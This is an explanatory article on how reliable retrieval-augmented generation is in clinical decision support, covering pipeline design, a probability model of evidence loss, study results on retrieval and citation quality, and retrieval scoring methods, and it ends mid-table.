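# Reliability of retrieval-augmented generation in clinical decision support, with attention to rare and complex cases

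## How retrieval-augmented clinical decision support works

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information about a particular patient at the moment of a decision. It includes computer alerts, order sets, patient summaries and diagnostic support. According to ONC's *Clinical Decision Support*, a reference page from the US federal office for health information technology, all of these need computer-readable medical knowledge, information about the patient, and a system that combines the two in real time. The simplest tools apply a fixed rule. For example, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, describes a program that flags a low potassium level when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug.

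A clinician can describe a case to a large language model in ordinary words, and the model writes an answer. On its own, the model can draw only on what it learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software also searches a library of guidelines, papers, case records or linked medical facts and gives the model what it finds along with the question. Most of the evidence on such systems comes from outside the clinic. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) surveyed 157 health care studies, of which 70 dealt with clinical decision support and 140 reported only offline tests.

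### Why developers add retrieval

Medical advice changes after a model's training ends. In 2024 the European Association of Urology advised doctors to consider the drug sacituzumab govitecan for patients whose metastatic urothelial carcinoma, a cancer of the urinary tract, had progressed after platinum chemotherapy and immunotherapy. The 2025 guideline dropped that recommendation after the drug's US approval for the disease was withdrawn. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this case. A model that repeats the 2024 advice can support it with evidence that was valid at the time, which makes the error hard to spot.

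*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens, using 721 multiple-choice questions written from pairs of older and newer guidelines. Each question offered the current recommendation, the superseded one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the superseded one 15.1% of the time. Accuracy fell gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the date when a model's training data ended. The researchers suggest that recent guidelines appear less often in training text. If so, a model may lack a recommendation even if it was published before that date. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) had earlier found the same reliance on outdated knowledge in all eight models it examined. When Guan and colleagues gave models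 search tools, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of about 3% to a gain of about 14%.

Retrieval can also give a model local protocols, which general training text may not contain. Hospital Israelita Albert Einstein in São Paulo, for example, has its own antibiotic guide, which specifies drug, dose, alternatives for allergic patients and length of treatment. Morales, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing antimicrobial stewardship using a retrieval-augmented generation large language model*, split the guide into 249 pieces and connected them to GPT-4. The system found the right protocol in 83% of cases, but the test used only ten simulated cases, and some authors are affiliated with the company Munai. Updating such a system means replacing a document, which is far cheaper than retraining a model.

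Retrieval also gives the clinician sources to check. US law exempts decision support software from regulation as a medical device only if it meets four conditions, one of which is that a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA advises developers to identify their sources, for instance by showing a guideline's date or version. It is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on suggestions from automated systems. The agency does not consider the review condition met for urgent decisions, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check. A language model without retrieval makes review harder because it can invent references. A retrieved passage is real, but it may not support the sentence next to it.

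### One question through the pipeline

A surgeon might ask whether a patient with a small tongue tumour and no enlarged lymph nodes needs a neck dissection, an operation to remove lymph nodes from the neck. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step a pipeline that could take such a question.

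The library is a single document, the 156-page German national guideline on cancer of the oral cavity. In the first step, called chunking, software cuts it into passages of about 400 tokens (words or parts of words), each overlapping the next by 64 tokens so that a sentence at a boundary keeps some of its context. According to *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026), large passages bring in irrelevant text, while small ones are easier to find but may lack the context that makes them usable. The obvious danger is that a recommendation ends up in one passage and its exception in the next.

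The software then builds two indexes. For the first, an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects have similar lists. The second records the words themselves, which helps with drug names and codes that an embedding can fail to distinguish. When the surgeon's question arrives, the retriever scores passages against it in both indexes and merges the two rankings. A slower model, the re-ranker, then reads the question together with each of the best 20 candidates and reorders them. The top five go to the language model. This number is usually written k, so here k = 5.

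Finally, the software combines the standing instructions, the surgeon's question and the five passages into a prompt. The model uses it to write an answer, ideally citing the chapter or recommendation that supports each statement. In the study, the five passages contained the relevant guideline text 92% of the time. An automated judge found fabricated or contradictory content in 42% of answers without retrieval and 4% with it. These results are good, but the setting was favourable because the researchers wrote the questions to cover the guideline and took the reference answers from it. The library was therefore almost certain to contain the information needed. The guideline dates from March 2021 and the last tests from July 2026. Retrieval reduces reliance on the model's ageing knowledge, but someone still has to keep the library up to date.

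Other developers make very different choices at each step. The decision-support prototype in *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and Differential Diagnosis with Knowledge Graphs* (2026) has a library of 19 entries, each describing a blood-count pattern typical of a class of disease, and retrieves three of them. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) searched 23.9 million PubMed articles, 29.9 million Wikipedia passages, 18 textbooks and a large set of guidelines, and gave the model 16 passages. Their basic version sends the question straight to the retriever and has no re-ranker. In their survey, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedicine*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this naive RAG, and call a pipeline with re-ranking advanced RAG. In modular RAG, the model can decide to search again or use another tool before it answers.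 They give typical response times of under 2 seconds for naive RAG, 2 to 5 seconds for advanced RAG and over 10 seconds for modular RAG, so clinicians wait longer for a more careful search.

A medical knowledge graph replaces passages with linked facts. It is a database of entities, such as diseases, symptoms, drugs and genes, joined by typed links called edges. One edge might connect ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne infection, to fever as a symptom, and another might connect it to doxycycline as a treatment. The software identifies the entities in the question, finds them in the graph and follows edges outward. It then gives the model a set of entities, a path between two of them or a small region of the graph, usually written out as text. A path can join facts that no single document states together. But if the graph's builders did not encode something as an edge, such as a dose adjustment or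 a doubtful finding, the software cannot find it by following edges.

### Three kinds of difficult case

Researchers usually call a disease rare when it affects fewer than 1 person in 2,000. The cutoff for an ultra-rare disease is often 1 in 50,000, but some studies use 1 in a million. For these diseases, a RAG system may have no guideline to retrieve, only a few case reports and a handful of edges in the knowledge graph. The model probably also learned little about them in training, because its training text drew on the same literature.

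An atypical presentation is a disease, common or rare, that appears with unusual, missing or misleading signs, such as a heart attack without chest pain. The search can fail in these cases even when the library is excellent, because the retriever looks for text that resembles the question, and the question doesn't match the usual description of the disease. Kim and colleagues report an example from an improved version of their pipeline, in which the model drafts an answer and the software uses that draft as the search query. For one sick child, the draft favoured parvovirus B19, so the software searched for parvovirus and retrieved no evidence for ehrlichiosis, the correct diagnosis.

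In a complex case, where the patient has several conditions or a record of hundreds of notes, the system may have to search the record as well as the library. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Evidence Localization in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2026) describes a pipeline that searches patient records to decide whether patients qualify for a trial. It cuts each patient's notes into passages and runs one search per eligibility criterion, on the reasoning that only a small subset of the notes bears on any one criterion. If the record search misses an old drug reaction, searching the guideline library will not recover it. The answer in a complex case also needs more facts, including how one condition alters the treatment of another.

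The three overlap, of course. A patient can have a rare disease, present oddly and have a thick file.

### How a fact reaches the answer

He and colleagues write the standard description of RAG as P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x,z) P(z|x). The probability of an answer y to a question x is a sum over documents z: the chance that the retriever picks the document, times the chance that the model writes that answer when it has the document in hand. The formula separates search from writing, which is useful, but the sum runs only over documents that the library contains. For difficult cases it helps to make the library a term of its own, and to follow a single necessary fact. Four probabilities are enough:

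- c: the library contains the fact. This is knowledge coverage.
- r: the search retrieves the fact, if the library contains it.
- u: the model uses the fact in its answer, if the search retrieved it.
- m: the model states the fact from training, if it did not arrive through retrieval.

The fact arrives through retrieval with probability c × r × u. The multiplication does not assume that the steps are independent, because each probability is conditional on the step before. The total chance that the answer contains the fact is

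P = (c × r × u) + (1 − c × r × u) × m.

For example, with invented values of c = 0.9, r = 0.5 and u = 0.6, retrieval delivers the fact with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27. If m = 0.40, the remaining 0.73 contributes 0.73 × 0.40 = 0.29, and the total is 0.56. If the same model states the fact with probability 0.60 when it answers the same question without retrieved material, this no-retrieval baseline is better than the full system.

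The loss comes entirely from the drop in m from 0.60 to 0.40. If the model had kept using its trained-in knowledge as readily as before, m would have stayed at 0.60 and the total would have been 0.71. In general, retrieval improves on the baseline b only when c × r × u exceeds (b − m) / (1 − m). In the example that threshold is one third, which the system would reach if r rose from 0.50 to about 0.62.

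Kim and colleagues found evidence that retrieval makes a model less likely to supply facts from its own knowledge when the passages lack them. Medical experts checked whether answers contained each must-have statement, a single fact that an adequate answer has to contain. For statements that none of the 16 retrieved passages supported, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.7% for completeness without the passages and 39.4% with them. GPT-4o scored 58.1% without them and 56.4% with them. One possible cause is that retrieval shortens answers, as Vollmer and colleagues found. Another is the instructions given to the model. Morales and colleagues prohibited their system from recommending drugs outside the hospital's protocols, which is meant to stop it from adding drugs from its own knowledge. That is reasonable if the aim is adherence to the protocol, but it can harm a patient whom the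 protocol does not cover.

There is also good evidence that u is below 1. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for search by giving models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline for 1,709 revisions. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but fully incorporated it into its recommendation in only 77.9%. Full incorporation is a strict standard, since one missing qualifier counts as a failure, but in a guideline the qualifier often determines which patients should get the drug.

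The table varies the illustration. All the numbers in it are invented.

| Situation | Baseline without retrieval | c × r × u | m | Total with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Same, with better search (r = 0.7) | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Weaker model, m falls by 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Stronger model, m falls by 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
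| Rare disease, thin library (c = 0.4) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

A stronger model has less to gain from retrieval, so a fall in m that a weaker model can offset leaves the stronger one worse off. Measured results follow this pattern. On five sets of medical exam questions, Kim and colleagues found that basic RAG raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 2.1 percentage points and lowered that of the much stronger GPT-5.4 by 2.6. Vollmer and colleagues used a library that contained nearly every answer and found large accuracy gains in weaker models but small or non-significant ones in strong models.

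In the rare disease row, the baseline is so low that even poor retrieval improves on it, but the fact is still missing from three out of four answers. Raising c to 0.9 would increase the total from 0.25 to 0.38 if everything else stayed the same. Retrieval can therefore help most where the library is least likely to contain the needed fact. For atypical presentations, r is usually the weak term. Complex cases are less reliable still, because an answer may need several facts. If it needs three, each with the 0.56 chance from the first example, and the three are independent, all of them appear only about 18% of the time.

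The arithmetic treats a fact as present or absent and has no term for false statements that irrelevant passages introduce, so it measures omissions better than errors. It also gives m a single value, although a model may behave differently after an empty search than after one that returns misleading text.

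## Where evidence is lost between the library and the answer

Studies that compare whole systems tend to favour retrieval. *RAG-X* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faults in medical RAG, cites a meta-analysis that found an odds ratio of 1.35 in favour of models with retrieval. For a model that answers 60% of questions correctly without retrieval, that would mean about 67% with it. A figure like this measures the whole pipeline, so it doesn't show whether a wrong answer came from a poor search or from a model that ignored a good passage.

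Kim and colleagues scored each stage separately. They had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B each answer 200 questions with and without retrieval. Half the questions came from patients and half were in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 judgements. Nine assessed passages and citations, and the other nine, all residents or clinical fellows, assessed the 800 answers without knowing which approach had produced them. The researchers posted the study in November 2025 and revised it in December 2026, adding newer models and clinical cases, but these 800 answers still come from two models released in 2024.

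### Must-have statements

Before anyone can judge whether a passage is useful, someone has to decide what a good answer contains. Manes, Ronn and colleagues (2024) had already done this for the patient questions in *K-QA*. They collected 1,212 questions that patients had typed to doctors on K Health, an online clinic, and had the company's physicians answer 201 of them. The physicians could use any reputable reference but no language model. A second group of doctors broke each answer into single facts, starting from a list drafted by GPT-4, and agreed on which facts were crucial ("must have") and which were supplementary ("nice to have").

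Splitting the answers into statements requires some judgement. For a question about high blood pressure in a diabetic patient, the doctors wrote a single must-have statement that treatment includes either an ACE inhibitor or an ARB (two classes of blood pressure drug), but not both. If they had written a must-have statement for each drug, an answer that correctly recommended only one would have lost marks. The 201 answers yielded 892 must-have statements, or about 4.4 each.

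The exam questions came from MedBullets, a preparation site that publishes an expert explanation with each question. For these, GPT-4o split the explanations into statements and chose the must-have ones. The patient and exam questions together gave 1,924 must-have statements. If the sampled patient questions were typical of their set, they contributed about 440, so GPT-4o probably selected roughly three quarters of the total from the expert explanations.

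An expert then compared each retrieved passage with each must-have statement for its question. A passage on the right topic counted as relevant only if it supported at least one statement fully or in part. In one training example, the statement was that people with diabetes should avoid sweets, and the correct label for a passage advising them to limit sweets to once or twice a week was "no support". This test is stricter than the one search engineers normally use and fairer for clinical work, but it relies on a single reference answer, so a passage that supports a different but acceptable treatment would count as irrelevant.

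### Scoring the search

Kim and colleagues used three measures, each for the top k passages. A small invented example shows how they differ.

Suppose the retriever returns four passages (k = 4) for each of two questions. The first question asks how to treat scabies. Its must-have statements are that permethrin cream is a standard treatment, that oral ivermectin is an alternative, and that close contacts need treatment too. The first and third passages support the permethrin statement, the fourth supports the ivermectin statement, and the second describes the mite's life cycle. The second question asks whether poison ivy is contagious between people. It has two must-have statements, but all four passages are about the comic-book character Poison Ivy.

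- **Precision@k** is the share of retrieved passages that are relevant. Three of the eight are, so Precision@4 is 37.5%.
- **Miss@k** is the share of questions for which no retrieved passage is relevant. That is true of one question in two, so Miss@4 is 50%.
- **Coverage@k** is the share of must-have statements that at least one retrieved passage supports. Two of the five have support, so Coverage@4 is 40%.

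The second permethrin passage raises precision but not coverage. Retrieving more passages can raise coverage while lowering precision. With only the top passage for each question, precision would be 50% and coverage 20%. With four passages, precision falls to 37.5% and coverage doubles to 40%.

Coverage@k corresponds to c × r in the earlier formula. A low score can therefore mean that the library lacks relevant evidence or that the search misses it, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

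### What the retriever found

The library held tens of millions of passages, but only 21.8% of the top 16 retrieved for each question were relevant, or about three and a half per question. For 31% of questions, none of the 16 was relevant. The passages supported 40.7% of must-have statements, but the original version of the paper reported 32.8%, so this figure is less settled than the other two.

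Retrieval was worse for exam questions than for patient questions. About 15% of the passages retrieved for exam questions were relevant, compared with 28% for patient questions. The search found no relevant passage for 37% of exam questions and 25% of patient questions. The top-ranked passage was irrelevant for 82% of exam questions and 63% of patient questions. The researchers attributed the gap to the medical histories and test results in exam questions, which can lead the search to irrelevant passages.

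A precision of 22% may be adequate for a short answer, which may need only three good passages. Coverage matters more, and it is also difficult to achieve for the exam questions. Each has perhaps 15 must-have statements and would need several complementary passages, but a retriever that scores each passage separately may return near-duplicates.

### What the models cited

The prompt told the models to cite sources and allowed them to add references of their own. The experts matched each of the 1,627 references in the answers with retrieval to the passages the model had received. GPT-4o gave 4.9 references per answer, of which 1.8 were to relevant passages, 2.6 were to irrelevant ones, and the rest were references it had added itself. Of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited, 41% were relevant, compared with 43% for Llama. Random selection would have given about 22%, so both models had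 some ability to pick out relevant passages. However, GPT-4o cited only 49% of the relevant passages it received, and Llama only 28%.

Llama more often cited sources from outside the retrieved material. These made up about 38% of its references, and the researchers could not find 77% of them online; many had invented titles or authors. Roughly 29% of all Llama's references were therefore untraceable, compared with just over 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o also cited more than two real but irrelevant sources per answer, and these take a clinician longer to catch than untraceable ones.

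Citations are an imperfect guide to what a model used. It may draw on a passage without citing it, or write a sentence from what it learned in training and attach a plausible source afterwards. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models use retrieved text. It covered five open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size). One experiment used 100 biomedical research questions with the answers yes, no or maybe, chosen because an automated judge had found that every retrieval method returned enough information to answer them.

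Even with this favourable material, the results depended heavily on the model. Llama-3.1-70B rose from 41% correct without retrieval to 66% with keyword search, while Qwen2.5-72B, which is almost the same size, went from 38% to 35%. On 100 questions, Qwen's 3-point drop could easily be chance, but the gap between the two models' changes is unlikely to be. Mixing in 20 unrelated documents lowered Llama-3.1-70B's score to 26%. An estimate of u, the chance that a model uses a fact it has received, therefore can't be carried over from one model to another.

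### What changed in the answers

Retrieval made the answers slightly less accurate overall. Kim and colleagues counted an answer as factual only if every statement in it was correct. By that standard, the share of factual answers from GPT-4o fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, or 12 more answers in 200 with at least one error. Llama's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%, a difference of two answers, which is too small to mean much. The share of individual statements that were correct fell by 1.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama.

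The gap between the two measures comes from the length of the answers, which averaged about 20 statements. If each statement were correct 98% of the time, independently of the others, about a third of 20-statement answers would contain an error. A small rise in the error rate per statement therefore leads to many more answers with errors. Whether an error matters to a patient depends on which statement is wrong, but all statements are weighted equally in the count.

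The researchers found some recurring causes among the answers that had become worse. GPT-4o judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL normal on its own but abnormal with retrieval, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 ng/mL that did not fit the patient. Asked for the safest amount of Advil to take at one time, GPT-4o answered 400 mg after retrieving studies that used 400 mg as their standard dose. When a patient asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, the models gave the duration of the illness without retrieval and the length of the flu season with it. The poison ivy search in the example above really happened, and Llama described the comic-book character. In the Advil and flu cases, the retrieved passages may have been accurate information about something else.

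Statements that cited relevant passages were the most reliable. In the original version of the study, 97.1% of such statements by GPT-4o were correct, compared with 95.2% of those that cited irrelevant passages. For Llama, the figures were 93.8% and 85.5%. These are associations, because the researchers did not assign evidence to statements. Obscure questions probably lead to both worse searches and more errors, which may explain some of these gaps.

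The original version of the paper sorted the must-have statements into three groups by what happened to their evidence, then compared how often each model's answers contained those statements with and without retrieval.

| Evidence for the must-have statement | GPT-4o without retrieval | GPT-4o with retrieval | Llama without retrieval | Llama with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 68.2% | 71.7% | 50.5% | 56.9% |
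| Retrieved but not cited | 65.3% | 60.6% | 57.2% | 56.0% |
| Not retrieved | 64.2% | 62.1% | 51.3% | 44.8% |

Both models improved where they cited supporting evidence and got worse everywhere else. Most must-have statements had no support in the retrieved passages, so overall completeness fell by 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 5.4 for Llama. The recalculated overall scores in the revised paper are all lower, but the drops are similar in size.

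The top two rows are less reliable than the bottom one because whether a passage is cited depends on the answer, and a model that includes a fact is more likely to cite the passage that supports it. Some of the improvement in the top row and some of the loss in the middle row would therefore appear even if the passages had no influence on the answers. The bottom row doesn't have this problem because retrieval finished before the model started answering. It is the table's best evidence for the loss of trained-in knowledge described earlier, although GPT-4o's drop is small.

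### Two repairs

Kim and colleagues then added two steps to the pipeline, neither of which involves retraining the retriever or the model that writes the answer.

The first is query reformulation, in which the software searches with the model's own draft answer and reasoning. A patient's description might mention a rash, a fever and a camping trip, while the draft names diseases and mechanisms, which are the terms that medical texts use. The researchers retrieved 256 passages per question on a set of exam questions, and the share judged relevant rose from 13% with the original questions to 32% with the drafts. They measured relevance with their own filtering model, so the exact numbers are rough. But the library was the same for both searches, and much of the missing evidence must have been there already, which means that r, and not only c, was low.

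Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue in *RAR²* that the wording of a complex medical question often fails to reflect the knowledge needed to answer it. Their method uses pairs of better and worse outputs to train the model to write out reasoning that guides both the search and the answer. It outperformed ordinary RAG on several biomedical question sets.

The second repair is evidence filtering. A small model classifies each retrieved passage by whether it contains supporting evidence for the question, and only passages that do are kept. Off-the-shelf models did this poorly. GPT-4o rejected about two thirds of the relevant passages, and Llama-3.1-8B kept more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. The researchers then trained Llama on the experts' 3,200 passage labels. After training, 59% of the passages it kept were relevant, and it kept 66% of all the relevant ones.

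In a typical batch of 16 passages with 3.5 relevant, such a filter would pass on about four, of which two or three would be useful. It would also discard a third of the relevant passages, so filtering alone reduces coverage. Combining it with reformulation makes sense because reformulation brings in more relevant passages, so losing some to the filter matters less.

The original version of the paper gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice medical questions with 32 retrieved passages. MedQA's questions come from US medical licensing exams and MedMCQA's from Indian medical entrance exams. The paper also uses medical questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro.

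| Question set | No retrieval | Conventional RAG | With filtering | With reformulation | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 63.6% | 70.2% | 73.0% | 74.0% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 63.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| MMLU | 73.8% | 73.8% | 76.0% | 77.2% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0% | 64.2% | 60.2% | 61.8% | 63.1% |

On MedQA, the repairs turned a loss into a gain of nearly seven points. The paper's headline result is the full pipeline's 12-point gain over the unaided model on MedMCQA, but conventional retrieval had already supplied 9 of those points. On MMLU-Pro, the repairs did not help. On MedXpertQA, a very hard set, accuracy remained low, rising from 13.6% to about 21%. Some of the paper's reported gains are the best of six retrieval depths. Its 9-point gain on MedQA, for example, came from retrieving 16 passages, whereas retrieving 32 gave a gain of 6.8 points.

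Replacing the retriever helped less. The researchers tried a classic keyword method and a newer embedding model, and neither was consistently better across the five sets. Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared four retrieval methods and found similarly small differences, mostly within one or two points.

Reformulation makes the quality of the search depend on the model's draft answer, and so on what the model learned in training. A roughly correct draft improves the search, but a wrong one steers it towards evidence for the mistake, as happened with the child with ehrlichiosis whose draft pointed to parvovirus B19. Filtering can't correct this, because it only chooses among passages that the search has already returned. In the earlier formula, reformulation raises r mostly where m is already reasonably high. For a patient with a rare disease or an odd presentation, m is likely to be lower, and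 the original question may be the better query. Running both searches and merging the results would be a safeguard, but it would add another search and more passages to filter.

### Stronger models gain less

For the revision, Kim and colleagues ran nine models on 2,374 questions from the five sets, with 32 passages per question. Seven were open models, from Llama-3.1-8B to gpt-oss-120b, and the other two were GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. They had not used any of these questions to train the filter or choose the settings. Models that did better without retrieval gained less from it.

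This was already true of GPT-4o in the original version. Unaided, it scored 92.2% on MedQA, 93.0% on MMLU and 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, and even the repaired pipeline did not improve these scores. On the two harder sets, GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points at the best retrieval depth. This fits the earlier arithmetic, since a model at 93% has only seven points left to gain.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues seem to contradict this. In their multiple-choice tests, retrieval hurt the smaller models most. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 75.7% to between 68.6% and 72.3%, depending on the library. Qwen2.5-72B stayed within two points of its baseline. Llama-3.1-70B also held steady with some libraries but lost about four points with a collection of online exchanges between patients and doctors.

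Different baselines may explain much of the disagreement. Both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B on MedMCQA, but without retrieval it scored 52.8% in one study and 80.8% in the other. The teams drew different samples of questions, but sampling can't account for 28 points, so the difference must come mainly from how they prompted the model or scored its answers. Retrieval added 9 points to the low baseline and took 5 to 7 points off the high one. Model size is therefore a poor guide to whether retrieval will help, and a reported gain means little without a check that the unaided model was set up to do its best. Baselines don't explain everything, though, since Mistral-7B had the lowest baseline in its study and still lost the most with retrieval.

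The benefit of retrieval also depends on the kind of question. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tested free-text answers, which they scored by word overlap with a reference answer, a crude measure of medical quality. Averaged over seven question sets, the best library improved the score by at most 1.18 points on a 100-point scale. The clear exception was a set of questions that experts had written from PubMed articles, where Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 21.65 to 27.43 when the library was PubMed. As in the oral cancer guideline test, the library suited the questions unusually well.

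### Published cases and hospital records

Exam questions are tidier than real patients' cases, so Kim and colleagues added two more clinical tests. The first used 1,278 Clinical Challenges from the JAMA family of medical journals, in eight specialties from cardiology to surgery. Each describes a patient and offers four options for the diagnosis or the next step. The models received the text and figure captions but no images, which was a handicap in dermatology and ophthalmology, the source of about half the cases.

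GPT-5.4 lost 5.0 points on these cases with conventional retrieval, about twice its loss on the exam questions. The two repairs recovered most of that loss but left the model about one point below its score without retrieval. This evidence suggests that a hospital using a model this strong would get slightly better diagnoses in such cases by switching retrieval off. It might still accept a small loss of accuracy for other benefits of retrieval, such as access to local protocols or sources that a clinician can check.

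Published cases are an imperfect test because a model may have been trained on them. That would raise its score without retrieval and make retrieval look less useful than it is. The researchers screened for this by checking whether a model could continue a case word for word from its opening, or reproduce a hidden wrong answer option.

Hospital records that were never public largely avoid the problem. The second test used 2,019 dermatology consultations from two hospitals in the Yale New Haven Health System, dated 2014 to 2023. The models received each note up to the dermatologist's assessment and ranked ten possible diagnoses, and the researchers scored the first five. They ran only the seven open models because the records could not leave the institution's computers. They took the diagnosis logged at the end of the hospital consultation as the correct answer and did not update it from later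 outpatient visits. They used another language model to check whether each predicted diagnosis matched the logged one. In earlier work on the same patients, a similar procedure found 81% of the matches that dermatologists recognised, so automated scores of this kind are probably somewhat low.

Matching against a log also gives no credit for a sensible diagnosis that the log omits, and it treats a missed emergency like any other miss. Two dermatology residents therefore reviewed the lists that Llama-3.1-8B produced for 40 of the records without retrieval, with conventional RAG and with the repaired pipeline. The three lists for each record were unlabeled and in random order, and an attending dermatologist settled disagreements. The reviewers found that each approach omitted a severe or urgent diagnosis documented for the patient in 6 of the 40 cases.

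That is 15%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 30%, and the review could easily have missed a modest difference between the approaches. The researchers treat the review as exploratory. They repeated the stage-by-stage analysis on JAMA cases, again using only Llama-3.1-8B, with 45 cases for the answers and 27 for the passages and citations. No expert has yet traced, passage by passage, how a model as strong as GPT-5.4 lost five points.

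## Why the search step misses relevant passages

Kim and colleagues' search found nothing relevant for 31% of questions, although reformulated queries found much more in the same library. Much of the problem is that retrievers score passages by how closely they match the query in words or topic. This works better for a question like "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol?" than for a patient's case.

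### How a retriever scores a passage

The standard keyword method is BM25. For a query q and a passage d, the score is

BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, d) × (k₁ + 1) / [f(t, d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / L)]

The sum runs over the words t in the query. f(t, d) is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, |d| is the length of the passage, and L is the average length of all passages. IDF (inverse document frequency) is high for words that few passages contain. A common version is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where n of the N passages contain the word. The constant k₁, often 1.2, makes each repeated mention add less to the score, and b, often 0.75, sets how much the score drops for long passages.

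Suppose "fever" occurs in 200,000 of a million passages and "ehrlichiosis" in 20. Their IDF values are 1.6 and 10.8. In a passage of average length, a single mention of ehrlichiosis adds 10.8 to the score, while ten mentions of fever add only 3.2. BM25 is therefore very good at finding passages that mention a rare disease when the query names it, but if the query lists only symptoms, the disease name adds nothing to a passage's score.

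Embedding search compares meaning instead, by computing the cosine similarity between the query's list of numbers and each passage's:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Cosine similarity compares two texts using the lists of numbers that an embedding model produces for them. It multiplies the lists position by position, adds up the products, and divides the total to remove the effect of the lists' overall size. A value of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means that the texts are unrelated. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" share no words, so BM25 gives no credit for the match, but a good embedding model places them close together. However, the model represents the whole passage with one list, which it produces before anyone has asked a question, so the detail that matters later may hardly affect it.

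Hybrid search uses both methods. Their scores are on different scales, so many systems combine the rankings instead, using reciprocal rank fusion. Each passage's combined score is the sum of 1 / (60 + rank) from the two lists. The 60 is a conventional constant that limits the advantage of ranking first.

| Passage | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | Calculation | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
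| A | 1 | 8 | 1/61 + 1/68 | 0.0311 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1/63 + 1/62 | 0.0320 |
| C | 20 | 1 | 1/80 + 1/61 | 0.0289 |

Passage B ranks first overall without being first in either list because the formula gives higher scores to passages that both methods find. This is usually sensible, but it can lower the rank of a passage that only one method finds. A passage that is first in the keyword list and missing from the embedding list scores 1/61, or 0.0164. One that is 50th in both lists scores 0.0182 and ranks above it. If only keyword search can find the name of a rare disease, fusion may push the one useful passage down the list.

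A re-ranker reads the query and the passage together, so it can relate a particular finding in the case to a particular sentence. But it is too slow to run on millions of passages, so it can't recover a passage that the faster scoring methods left out.

### Evidence that does not resemble the case

*A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of a query about an 82-year-old woman that ends by asking for the next test. The relevant document is about video-capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a small camera. To connect the query to the document, a clinician has to work out what is probably wrong and which test would show it. BM25 and cosine similarity don't do this reasoning.

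Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 15 retrievers on *R2MED*, a benchmark of 876 queries of this kind. A document counts as relevant if it supports the answer and the reasoning behind it, whether or not it resembles the question. They scored the retrievers from 0 to 100 with nDCG@10, which gives more credit when relevant documents rank higher in the first ten results. The best retriever, NV-Embed-v2, averaged 31.4, compared with 63.2 on a set of general search tasks.

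Scores varied widely by type of question. On 118 exam questions that asked for a diagnosis, with textbooks as the library, BM25 scored 2.6 and the best model 19.9. On 97 questions about which examination to order, the figures were 0.7 and 12.3. Questions about treatment were easier, at 23.7 and 47.4, probably because they are more likely to name the disease. When GPT-4o first drafted a hypothetical answer to use as the query, BM25's average rose from 15.1 to 37.7, higher than any retriever's average with the original questions. The keyword formula was the same in both tests, so the wording of the case must have been the main obstacle.

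The researchers chose these queries because they were difficult, so the scores don't measure how often retrieval fails on ordinary clinical questions. GPT-4o made the first judgements of relevance, though medically trained reviewers checked them. Some relevant documents may have gone unjudged because no retriever found them.

Searches within a patient's own record run into the same difficulty. *CliniQ* (2025), a benchmark for such searches, divides the matches between a query and a note into five types. The hardest are implied matches, where the note never states what the clinician is looking for, as when insulin on a drug list implies diabetes. The best retriever scored below 60 out of 100 on these, whereas BM25 scored over 80 on exact matches. *DR.EHR* (2025) reports results on the same benchmark for a general embedding model and for one trained for record search on synthetic data and facts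 from a medical knowledge graph. The scores below are averages of three ranking measures.

| How the note matches the query | General model | Record-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Same words | 86.8 | 97.3 |
| Synonym | 71.6 | 86.0 |
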